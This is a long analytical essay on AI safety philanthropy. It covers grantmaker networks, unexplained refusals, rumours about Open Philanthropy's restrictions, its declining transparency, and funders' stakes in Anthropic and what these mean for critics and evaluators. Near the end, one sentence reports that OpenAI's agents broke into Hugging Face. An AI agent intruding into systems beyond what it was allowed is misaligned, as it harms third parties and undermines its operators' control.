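In June 2025 Green-Lowe tried to count the people who evaluate AI safety grants by looking up staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he thought supplied the vast majority of the money. He sorted them by background, giving partial credit for partial experience, mainly to find out how many had worked in political advocacy.

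| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The borderline cases include jobs that Longview was still filling. The census also left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders and, where Green-Lowe could tell the teams apart, staff who worked only on technical research. The full number was therefore higher, but probably still well under a hundred.

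Green-Lowe concluded that researchers outnumbered advocates on the funders' teams by almost four to one, and he thought this explained why funders preferred research to groups like his. The ratio depends on his weights, and several of these funders had just turned him down, but the head count is harder to dispute. In his next post, he wrote that he had found nobody on these teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation, so he thought they had invented their methods or learned them from each other.

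Some people also judge applications for more than one funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders, and three of the six served again in 2025. According to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the evaluators for Lightcone Commons include one of those three, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who was a recommender in 2025. CAIP's list of funders that had turned it down included MIRI and Scott Alexander, a recommender in 2024. Applicants who count funders may therefore overestimate how many independent chances they have.

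New grantmakers can become influential quickly, so a cautious critic also has to avoid offending people who might become grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance staff, named four people his team had hired as students or recent graduates and wrote that they "all moved tons of money" within 18 months.

### How an opinion travels

Reputation affects grants most directly through references, which grantmakers seek from each other and from people who have worked with the applicant. One Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender told CAIP, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." Green-Lowe believed that some of the people funders consulted were quite junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, and that grantmakers listened to them partly because they were friends.

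Sometimes an applicant's former colleague is a grantmaker. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund also worked at CAIP until February 2024, and the fund rejected CAIP's application the next month. Green-Lowe repeatedly asked this manager what was wrong. The manager said only that political advocacy seemed unpromising and that CAIP didn't seem to be getting the right results. It isn't clear whether the manager had any part in the decision. Someone who has worked inside an organization may know its faults better than anyone else, or may still be annoyed about an old disagreement, and the applicant can't respond to either kind of reference if it never sees it.

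Other donors may also follow the largest one. Suppose half of applicants deserve a grant, and the largest funder refuses 40% of the deserving ones and 80% of the rest. After a refusal, the chance that an applicant deserves a grant drops from 50% to 33%, so a smaller donor has good reason to be wary. If the funder refused because of a critical blog post, the smaller donor might want to ignore the refusal, but it usually won't know the reason.

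Donors may also share advisers. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff could advise a new donor without considering Moskovitz's reputation, and thought such a donor should set up a separate organization. Moskovitz replied that Open Philanthropy already worked successfully with other donors and that, as far as he knew, he didn't get in their way.

Employers are a third channel, because an organization that expects to ask a funder for a renewal in six months may hesitate to hire that funder's best-known critic. Lightcone Commons claims on its website that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", though it is advertising an alternative to those funders. There is little direct evidence of employers rejecting critics for this reason. The closest case is Cremer's account of senior scholars who had influence over junior researchers' positions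 and feared Open Philanthropy's reaction.

Grantmakers can also be employers. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), which announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, explains that the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research and policy work. A researcher who irritates one of them might lose both a grant and a later job offer.

Critics might also lose invitations to shared offices and conferences. Lightcone, which depended on a few big funders, used to run an office for people in the field. It cost about $3 million to operate in 2022, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* Anyone who lost a desk there would have missed conversations in which people hear about jobs and find collaborators. It is unclear whether anyone has lost a desk or an invitation for criticizing a funder. Green-Lowe, at least, attended the LessOnline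 conference the same year he published his series.

Grantees who offend a funder can look for another donor, but housing and friendships may be the hardest losses to replace. Many people in the field live in a few places, such as Berkeley, and some share houses. That is why a Long-Term Future Fund manager's list of conflicts of interest included housemates as well as romantic partners. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it". Cremer said she had lost friends over "Democratising Risk".

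Grantmakers may also feel this pressure. Green-Lowe pointed out that overruling a manager who prefers research could hurt a grantmaker's career or social life, while ignoring an outside consultant would not hurt either.

### Discouraging rival grant programs

The most specific complaint about informal influence came from Habryka in the 2024 thread. He wrote that he had worked for many years on projects to bring in more funders, and that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him several times. The two projects he named were the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "S-Process" for making grants, which he had helped develop, and Lightspeed Grants, a faster program that Lightcone started in 2023.

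Habryka was complaining partly about an ordinary refusal. He had wanted Open Philanthropy to help pay for Lightspeed's development and operations. After six months of delays, he wrote, it told him "out of the blue" that it would fund only LessWrong, without ever having asked what the other work would cost. But he thought years of discouragement had mattered more. He had "mostly picked up" on it in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

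Moskovitz replied that they both wanted more diverse funding, and that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka from pursuing it. With that wording, he accepted Habryka's account without confirming it. He regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. He said that when FTX appeared, the field had seemed to be getting more than one big funder.

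The staff may have thought these projects were a poor use of Habryka's time, and could have advised against them without wanting to keep out competitors. Another commenter was puzzled by the complaint because Tallinn was already paying for the grants, so it seemed natural for him to pay for the programs too. Habryka conceded that this wasn't a crazy view, but said that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors besides Tallinn. Still, when a major funder's employees say that a project is a waste of time, a grantee may take this as a prediction about its next grant.

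Others in the thread disagreed about how common this was. One agreed that senior people in EA had discouraged attempts to find more donors, and regretted having advised people against taking well-paid jobs to fund their donations. Another hadn't seen many such cases.

The $21.29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for its late 2023 round included $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed. Habryka said he stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for Lightcone's other projects. Lightcone Commons uses the same process as Lightspeed, and Habryka expected about $5 million from Moskovitz for its first round. The discouragement may have helped delay a rival grant program by a few years, but it didn't prevent one.

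### Moves between funders, grantees and companies

People in the field change jobs often, and some hold two at once. Asya Bergal joined the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and also worked at Open Philanthropy. Max Daniel, chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, worked at both that fund and Open Philanthropy until he stepped down from the fund in August 2023.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and considered people's uncertainty about this a significant problem. He wanted to get away from philanthropy's "particular power dynamics". He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role were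 clearer, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. If people couldn't tell whether a co-founder still influenced grants, they probably couldn't tell which of his colleagues and friends did either.

Some people have moved from the funder to an AI company. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from early 2019 until the end of October 2025, then moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He showed both organizations' communications staff his post about the move before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

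When people move between grantmakers, AI companies and grantee organizations, criticism of one organization can feel like criticism of several. A researcher who publicly attacks a grantmaker's judgment may need that person's cooperation two years later, when the grantmaker works at a company whose models the researcher wants to study. But people who have made these moves may also understand complaints better. A grantmaker who used to be a grantee knows what it is like to wait six months for an answer.

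### What the networks are good for

Grantmakers have good reasons to rely on people they know. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate, and measures of quality that they can't game are hard to find. Many of the best grants are small, according to Lightcone Commons. Spending weeks investigating a $10,000 request makes little sense if a trusted person who has worked with the applicant can say in five minutes whether the applicant finishes projects.

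What former colleagues know about an applicant is especially useful in AI governance, where it may take years to learn whether a grant helped. Green-Lowe saw this lack of feedback as a reason to score applications against written criteria. But a written score doesn't show whether an applicant is honest, which a former colleague often knows. The colleague can also be wrong, and then five funders who ask the same person will all make the same mistake.

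Critics benefit from these networks too, because funders might not reply to a stranger who raised the same objections. One participant in the 2024 thread remarked that in most movements, a main donor would never have such a conversation with critics. Moskovitz listened to Habryka partly because Habryka knew Open Philanthropy's staff well. Green-Lowe got comments on his drafts from the funders he was criticizing, and he urged readers to ask their grantmaker friends about his proposals at parties.

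### When several funders are in effect one

Funders that depend on the same money or the same people's judgment are in effect one funder, because a grantee who loses one is likely to lose the others. By this standard, the Long-Term Future Fund was once only partly separate from Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had provided EA Funds' whole operations budget over the previous year and a substantial part of the money for two of its funds. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy. The organizations then decided to separate further.

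Other funders overlap in narrower ways. Tallinn was the main donor behind both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so an applicant who lost his confidence could have lost both as sources of funding. In fall 2026, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals for about $10 million in grants. Applicants had one chance with the two funders in that call, though the funders could still disagree about other work.

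Lightcone Commons is harder to classify because its funders share applications and most evaluations but can't veto each other's grants. When two funders want the same project, they split the amount both would pay in proportion to their budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. The first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. If the project's leader then offends the first funder, which drops out, the second can pay the whole $150,000, and the leader loses no funding. But if the leader offends an evaluator both funders rely on, the project could lose all of it.

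Funders with different opinions can still run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI, as do those of donors who work at AI companies. A crash in AI company valuations could therefore leave several funders with less money at once. Every remaining grant would then be harder to replace, even though the crash had nothing to do with anyone's criticism.

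There is also good evidence that the big funders don't simply copy each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept supporting Lightcone after Good Ventures stopped. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees too, but that specific information made him doubt some of the others. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choices. His comment suggests that funders don't always hear unfavorable information about a grantee, or aren't always persuaded by it.

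Several funders turned CAIP down. They may have studied its record separately and reached the same conclusion, or they may have heard the same story from the same few people. Green-Lowe couldn't tell which from their brief replies.

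## Unexplained grant decisions and guesses about what funders want

When a funder rejects a group without giving a reason, the group still has to decide what to change before reapplying. The problem may have been a vague budget, or a grantmaker who ran out of time that quarter. But the group's director also remembers the blog post that criticized the funder's strategy, and the advisor with unfashionable politics. A group that applies perhaps once a year can't test these explanations one at a time. It is safer to avoid everything that might have counted against it, and keeping quiet about the funder is one of the easiest precautions.

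A funder that holds nothing against its critics can still discourage criticism, because grantees decide whether to speak by estimating the added risk, and an unexplained refusal gives them little to base that estimate on. Grantees that overestimate the risk also tend to stay wrong for longer than those that underestimate it, because they keep quiet and never find out how the funder would have reacted.

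Guesses about what funders want can also become norms. One forum writer, who knew people at Open Philanthropy, complained that AI safety groups were playing down the catastrophes they most wanted to prevent. The writer blamed "deference to the vibe" among both grantmakers and grantees, who all assumed that speaking plainly about motives would be badly received. People therefore avoided it, and it came to seem embarrassing. The writer doubted that a group would lose its grant for being 20% or 30% more explicit. Another user replied that nonprofit leaders mostly worry about smaller losses, such as having to fire a few people. The writer then conceded that an outspoken group would be "on a shorter leash".

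### The right-of-center rumor

In late 2024 applicants had to guess which areas Good Ventures had left that June, because nobody had published a list. On November 6, in Tremlett's thread, Austin Chen reposted Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center." Open Philanthropy had also never funded three projects Chen was involved in, the prediction market Manifold, the funding platform Manifund and the conference Manifest. Chen thought they had been too hard to evaluate at first, and speculated that the choice of speakers at Manifest later made them a reputational risk.

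Zachary Robinson denied this the next day, writing "This is false." Habryka asked him to say at least whether he had talked to anyone at Open Philanthropy. He suggested it would be better to reply that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political groups, but that "even slightly" was too strong. Six readers marked Robinson's comment as helpful, which puzzled another user in Tremlett's thread. One of the six said they had mostly wanted to thank the leader of an organization for commenting at all.

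A week later, on November 14, Luke Muehlhauser tried to clear up misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that AI policy work aimed at conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected" and that his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to several funders.

About four hours later, a user called Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them. Jason asked whether readers should infer anything from the omission, since such a careful post would surely have mentioned it.

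On November 19, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said "some time ago" that it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy", thought they might shift, and said they were pretty far from the rule in Habryka's rumor. Good Ventures also funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship, which places people in government. A few hours later, another user, David Mathers, asked which kinds were excluded. Nobody answered in *lukeprog's Quick takes*.

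The rumor was exaggerated but reflected a real restriction. Muehlhauser's account ended up close to the wording Habryka had suggested to Robinson. Habryka was confident that most readers of the original post had concluded that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants. He thought this impression had done real harm, though he was glad that he and Jason had cleared it up.

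Muehlhauser didn't think the restriction should change what people did. His team had looked for right-of-center policy projects for years, and other donors had millions of dollars available for them, maybe tens of millions, but there weren't enough good projects. But people who believe a funder is closed to them may not apply, so a rumor could cause some of the shortage. Habryka said Muehlhauser mostly didn't meet the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser told him to send those people to Open Philanthropy's open call.

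An unclear limit can deter grantees more than a clear one. Suppose a think tank has ten ideas for projects with conservatives, and its main donor would object to two of them strongly enough to end a $1 million grant. If the director knows which two, the think tank can drop them and pursue the other eight. If not, each idea carries a 20% chance of losing the grant, or an expected loss of $200,000, and the director may drop all ten. The director would be even more cautious if they believed Habryka's claim in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that projects had to be obviously low in reputational risk.

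People also had to guess at the donor's motive. In late November, Mathers wrote in Tremlett's thread that there was nothing wrong with Good Ventures refusing to fund ideas it thought were bad, but that refusing in order to keep its influence among Democrats would be "a lot dodgier". Mathers leaned toward the second explanation but wasn't sure. When Good Ventures opened up to a wider range of this work in October 2025, Berger wrote that he hoped to develop clearer parameters over time and share them.

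### What the wrong guesses show

Muehlhauser also wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy didn't fund something were wrong. He said that Open Philanthropy very often thought the work was good but didn't consider itself the right funder, or had other priorities that quarter. He knew far more about these decisions than the people guessing, although he also had an interest in how the organization looked. Habryka objected that readers couldn't discard the wrong guesses because Muehlhauser hadn't said which ones he meant. Habryka suspected that most of them basically predicted what Good Ventures would fund. Both men could be right, because someone can misjudge why a group was turned down and still correctly predict that it won't be funded next time.

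If most guesses about what funders want are wrong, funders have a good reason to publish more. Jason didn't think it was fair to criticize donors for declining work that conflicts with their values, but thought a donor as important as Good Ventures should be fairly open about the niches it won't fund, because people plan careers around them. Someone who cares about one of those niches might do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating to it. People who guess wrong may give up on work that the donor would have supported.

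Some wrong guesses come from reading too much into a real fact. Habryka knew that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, and he inferred that it had never taken any. Muehlhauser replied in January 2025 that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again if the center needed the money.

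In another case, fear of the funder made a false story harder to correct. A forum user reported hearing that Open Philanthropy had promised an AI safety project a grant and then, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund also offered the project money, cut the grant by exactly that amount. The user wouldn't name the project, partly to protect its chances with Open Philanthropy, so an Open Philanthropy employee couldn't identify the grant and could only invite people to send details privately or through an anonymous form.

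Someone involved then explained that the other fund's $200,000 had come first. Open Philanthropy had approved a lower-end budget minus that amount, so it hadn't broken any promise. The user apologized. The person involved still thought it was "pretty off" for Open Philanthropy to subtract the full amount without talking to the other fund. But they regretted not making clear that part of the other fund's money wasn't restricted to the program Open Philanthropy was paying for.

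### What one refusal shows

A critic who gets turned down will wonder whether the criticism was the reason. Suppose the critic initially sees a 50% chance that the funder is vindictive. Suppose also that a fair funder refuses 80% of applicants, whether or not they have criticized it, and a vindictive funder refuses 90% of critics. The 80% figure fits Muehlhauser's remark that Open Philanthropy declines "the vast majority" of opportunities. After one refusal, the chance that the funder is vindictive rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

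| What the critic has seen | Chance that the funder is vindictive |
|---|---|
| No decisions yet | 50% |
| One refusal | 53% |
| Five independent refusals | 64% |
| Five independent refusals, then one acceptance | 47% |
| One acceptance and no refusals | 33% |

One refusal is very weak evidence because the critic would probably have been turned down anyway. An acceptance is stronger evidence because a fair funder is twice as likely to give one (20% against 10%). It takes about six refusals to cancel one acceptance. Five refusals from the same funder are unlikely to be independent, since a weak proposal can fail every time for the same reason. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high.

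Losing a renewal is more informative, because most grantees in good standing expect to get one. If a fair funder refuses 20% of renewals and a vindictive one refuses 60% of its critics' renewals, a single refusal raises a critic's estimate of the chance that the funder is vindictive from 50% to 75%. This assumes that the critic's work was as good as other grantees' work, which the critic may not be able to judge well.

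If a funder gave believable reasons for some of its refusals, those refusals would look less suspicious, but the unexplained ones would look more so. Suppose a fair funder gives a convincing reason for 60% of its refusals, and a vindictive one does so for only 30%, because it has to make the reasons up. In the original example, a refusal with a convincing reason would lower the critic's suspicion to 36%. A refusal without one would raise it to 66%, compared with 53% when the critic doesn't expect reasons.

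### How Open Philanthropy became less open

Open Philanthropy used to publish much more than it does now. Its co-founder, Karnofsky, wrote in 2007 that when large foundations kept their reasoning confidential, all he saw was "mind-blowing arrogance", and that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives.

The "Open" in Open Philanthropy's name, chosen in 2014, stood partly for transparency. Its staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). They also published in-depth explanations of most grants, including their reservations. When they skipped one, they linked to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, which listed two main reasons, the staff time required and grantees' discomfort with what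 the staff wanted to say. The staff wanted to be able to skip some explanations without this looking "extremely unusual". Even then, the explanations covered only the grants Open Philanthropy made, not the applicants it turned down, but applicants could study them to learn what impressed or worried its staff.

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped explaining every grant in detail. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that two blog posts on the case for working on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours, plus time from many other people. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because much of the reasoning came from long conversations with experts. He also worried about harassment, tipping off political opponents, and being mistaken for anti-technology alarmists. Open Philanthropy would still list nearly all grants in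 a public database and write about many of them. It also began to avoid the word "transparency", which he thought implied that it would explain everything.

Five months later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) added that the organization had learned less from public comments than he once expected. He struggled to think of a case where an unexpected commenter had changed its views by raising an important new point. Its most useful criticism came from a few well-informed people, who tended to have some relationship with it beyond the public discussion. He acknowledged that he also needed public debate less now that he was an insider who could usually get the information he wanted.

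Relying on these people makes sense if they speak freely. But those who know a funder well often depend on its money or goodwill, so they may have the most to lose by being candid.

Karnofsky tried to reassure critics by writing that he generally didn't think less of people for criticizing Open Philanthropy and would like to see more criticism. The people who read his draft generally found this surprising, so he added a section to explain it. He did think less of people who misrepresented the organization. That is a reasonable standard, but the less a funder publishes, the more its critics have to guess, and the more likely they are to misrepresent it by accident.

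Several readers replied that Karnofsky had mostly considered the drawbacks and benefits for Open Philanthropy. One said its published research had saved them months of work. Another argued that as an organization becomes more expert, publishing helps it less and everyone else more.

When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it wrote that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well". Its new website showed featured grants for each fund instead of one central database. The old database had gaps too. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of grants updated in 2025, estimated that the database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks in 2025.

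Coefficient Giving still answers some questions. After the renaming, the forum user Ozzie Gooen was sad to hear that its team for comparing catastrophic risks was gone, apparently since mid-2025, and knew of no public announcement. Someone from the organization replied that its leaders were considering other ways forward, and volunteered that a second research team had wound down because its members had left for other jobs.

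### Why funders don't explain refusals

Explaining 1,000 refusals a year, at two hours each, would take about one person's working year. A large funder could afford the salary, but the explanations would have to come from the grantmakers who made the decisions, and they are already short of time. Even a brief private reply isn't guaranteed. One forum user who tracked his attempts to contact Open Philanthropy's staff had received at least one reply in 22 of 42 cases by April 2024. He would have preferred a ten-second message saying that they didn't plan to look into the matter.

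Privacy is a better reason to keep a refusal from the public than to withhold the explanation from the applicant. If a funder thinks the director seems disorganized, saying so online would be cruel, but saying so in an email might be useful. Comments that a former colleague made in confidence are harder to pass on, because the applicant may work out who made them.

Giving applicants feedback can also start a public argument. When funders gave Green-Lowe brief reasons for turning down the Center for AI Policy, he repeated them in public posts arguing that funders undervalued advocacy. He was entitled to do this, and readers learned from it, but a cautious grantmaker might decide it is safer to send a form letter.

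Moskovitz drew a similar conclusion from the 2024 thread. When asked why Good Ventures hadn't communicated more thoroughly on the forum, he answered, "Because we've communicated on the forum before." He also complained of the "give an inch, fight a mile" attitude in EA and wrote that people used additional information as "additional attack surface area".

His frustration is understandable, but his policy also leaves grantees who never argued with him with less information. Gooen replied that short answers about specific decisions were much more useful than polished blog posts, and that it would be worth spending $10 million or more on professional help to improve these conversations. Another commenter thought Good Ventures had been less open lately, so more confusion was building up "under the surface" and came out all at once whenever someone like Moskovitz was willing to talk.

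## Funders' financial ties to AI companies and criticism of those companies

Grantees may also worry that criticizing an AI company will offend a funder who partly owns it. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest AI safety donors, were early investors in Anthropic, and many of the next large donors will probably be Anthropic employees. If these ties make grantees hold back criticism of AI companies, the harm could be worse than a few badly chosen grants, because these companies build the systems that AI safety researchers worry about.

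A funder that owns Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest even if all its grantees regularly criticize Anthropic, because the conflict lies in the funder's incentives. Showing a chilling effect would also require evidence that grantees withheld or softened their views. Critics of the funders have published much more about these incentives than about whether grantees censor themselves.

### OpenAI and the first investors in Anthropic

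In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over its safety work but no shares. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its write-up that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

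Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI and started Anthropic with five others. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela Amodei is its president. Karnofsky joined its staff in early 2025.

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large investment round, in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested. The current value of their stakes is much harder to find. Before a company lists its shares, it has to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting stock, but it need not disclose smaller holdings.

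The only detailed figures for Moskovitz's shares come from a hostile critic. In a post on X calling for Congress to investigate Anthropic, Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put his shares into Good Ventures. According to the post, they were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The 15-fold growth in Bass's figures is believable. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported a valuation of close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, a roughly 16-fold rise. A shareholder's stake would normally grow a little less than the company's valuation because the company keeps issuing new shares. But if the $500 million is wrong, so is the $7.7 billion. Private foundations report their assets every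 year on a public tax form, which could confirm either number.

Raising money from several funders doesn't necessarily free a group from these ties. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a safety research group, lists five main supporters for 2025:

- Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money
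- Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt and his wife founded
- the AI Safety Fund, which has the backing of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft started
- Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which itself began with a large Open Philanthropy grant

Having five funders protects FAR.AI well if one of them takes offense at something it publishes about that funder's grantmaking, but less well if it publishes something damaging about Anthropic. This is because all five have some connection to Anthropic, although the connections vary a lot in strength and the Georgetown center's is remote.

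### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They had been priced the day before at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The share count supports this. According to Anthropic's filings, 846.8 million shares were 5% of the total on June 30, which implies about 16.9 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at $83, not counting any issued since.

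Much of this wealth may go to charity. The table converts the estimates that Canelakes collected to the $83 price.

| Source of donations | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
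| Anthropic's match on those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable; founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year |

These totals can change quickly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price in October. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth about 40% more. If Bass's figure is right and was based on that private price, and Good Ventures hasn't sold any shares, its stake would have grown to nearly $11 billion.

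Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) found that charities were hoping for donations to causes from global health to animal welfare. But even 1% of the first three rows combined would be about $1.4 billion, not far below the $1.8 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for the whole field in 2026. Even if donors spread that over several years, Anthropic and its staff could become one of the field's largest sources of money.

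These donors would have a more personal conflict of interest than Moskovitz. An early investor may not care much if a grantee criticizes Anthropic's policy on testing, but an Anthropic founder may have written that policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a trust of people with no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic also wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so an evaluator supported by the fund would be taking money from a company it might have to evaluate.

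Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. Groups that campaign for laws Anthropic dislikes are therefore less likely to come to depend on the fund. But Anthropic supports some advocacy in other ways, including $40 million this year for Public First Action, which promotes AI safeguards.

The prospect of a grant can also affect what people say. A director who hopes to apply to Anthropic employees for funding in 2027 has a reason to be careful now about criticizing the company, even if no employee has ever thought about the director's organization. In the earlier model of a grantee's decision, the amount at stake should include grants the grantee hopes to get as well as those it already has.

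### Bak-Coleman's argument about evaluators

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applied the worry about funding to evaluators, the groups that test AI models and check companies' safety claims. The AI Evaluator Forum had published an open letter about putting evaluators inside AI companies, which urged companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman examined how independent the forum's twelve members were.

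Bak-Coleman found a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities, and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the evaluators he discusses, used to work for OpenAI, for Longview, and for a Georgetown research center that received EA money. Bak-Coleman acknowledged that a few members don't fit the pattern.

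Bak-Coleman then applied a test from the conflict-of-interest policy of METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Under the policy, staff are supposed to imagine publishing all the details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. He thought many outsiders would. He asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity connected to them stood between the companies and the inspectors.

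METR wrote its conflict-of-interest test for staff who work on a particular assessment. Bak-Coleman extended it to an organization's donors and its employees' previous jobs. The test is harder to apply there because almost anyone who knows enough to evaluate an advanced AI model has worked with people at the companies. If outsiders distrusted everyone with such a link, very few evaluators would be left.

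His comparisons with other industries are more persuasive for direct funding than for shares held by a foundation. He links to a Cochrane review of medical research, which found that studies were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions when the manufacturer of the drug or device sponsored them. The review is good evidence that money can affect published findings, even among researchers who probably thought they were being honest. But those manufacturers were paying for research on their own products, whereas Good Ventures invests in one AI company, also funds work on that company's competitors, and pays for grants that another organization has investigated.

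Bak-Coleman was mostly arguing about legitimacy. He wrote that the question was whether the public could trust these evaluators enough for their oversight to mean anything, and he didn't claim that any of them had hidden a result. If he is right, even completely candid evaluators have a problem, because people may not believe a favorable report. Showing self-censorship would require different evidence, such as a draft whose conclusions someone softened after thinking about a donor.

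### Shares held for charity

Defenders of these donors can reply that shares held for charity don't make the donor richer. Once Moskovitz has given Anthropic shares to a foundation, he can't sell them and keep the money. If they rise in value, the gain goes to the causes the foundation supports, such as malaria programs and AI safety groups.

Bak-Coleman anticipated this reply and said he was concerned about the structure and how it looks, whatever the donors intend. He is partly right, because a donor who wants to fund more work still benefits when the foundation has more money, and so do the foundation's grantees. Some donors may also believe that Anthropic's success makes the world safer, which would give them a reason to dislike attacks on the company even if they owned none of it.

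But the transfer removes personal profit, the strongest motive for punishing a critic. A foundation can also sell its shares and invest in something else, though Anthropic's early holders may have to wait up to 180 days after the listing. If Good Ventures sold its whole stake in 2027, most of its financial conflict of interest over Anthropic would disappear, but its staff would still have the same friendships and opinions. If grantees then became more critical of Anthropic, it would suggest that the shares had discouraged criticism.

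The founders' pledge is less reassuring because it is revocable. Until the founders transfer the shares, they can change how much they give and who receives it.

### Money for scrutiny and the price of AI shares

Even if no donor interferes, a large part of the money for outside scrutiny now depends on the success of the companies under scrutiny. For example, Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan called outside scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". She pointed out that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that much of the next wave of such funding depends on the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

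Her $36 million is about equal to one year of Coefficient Giving's commitment to Redwood, which is more than $70 million over two years. When Redwood was new, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it totaling $9.42 million, according to a record copied by Longterm Wiki. The later growth can't all be due to AI share prices, since the perceived danger from AI has grown too. But when Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for GiveWell in July 2026, it acknowledged that much of the funding it expected depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

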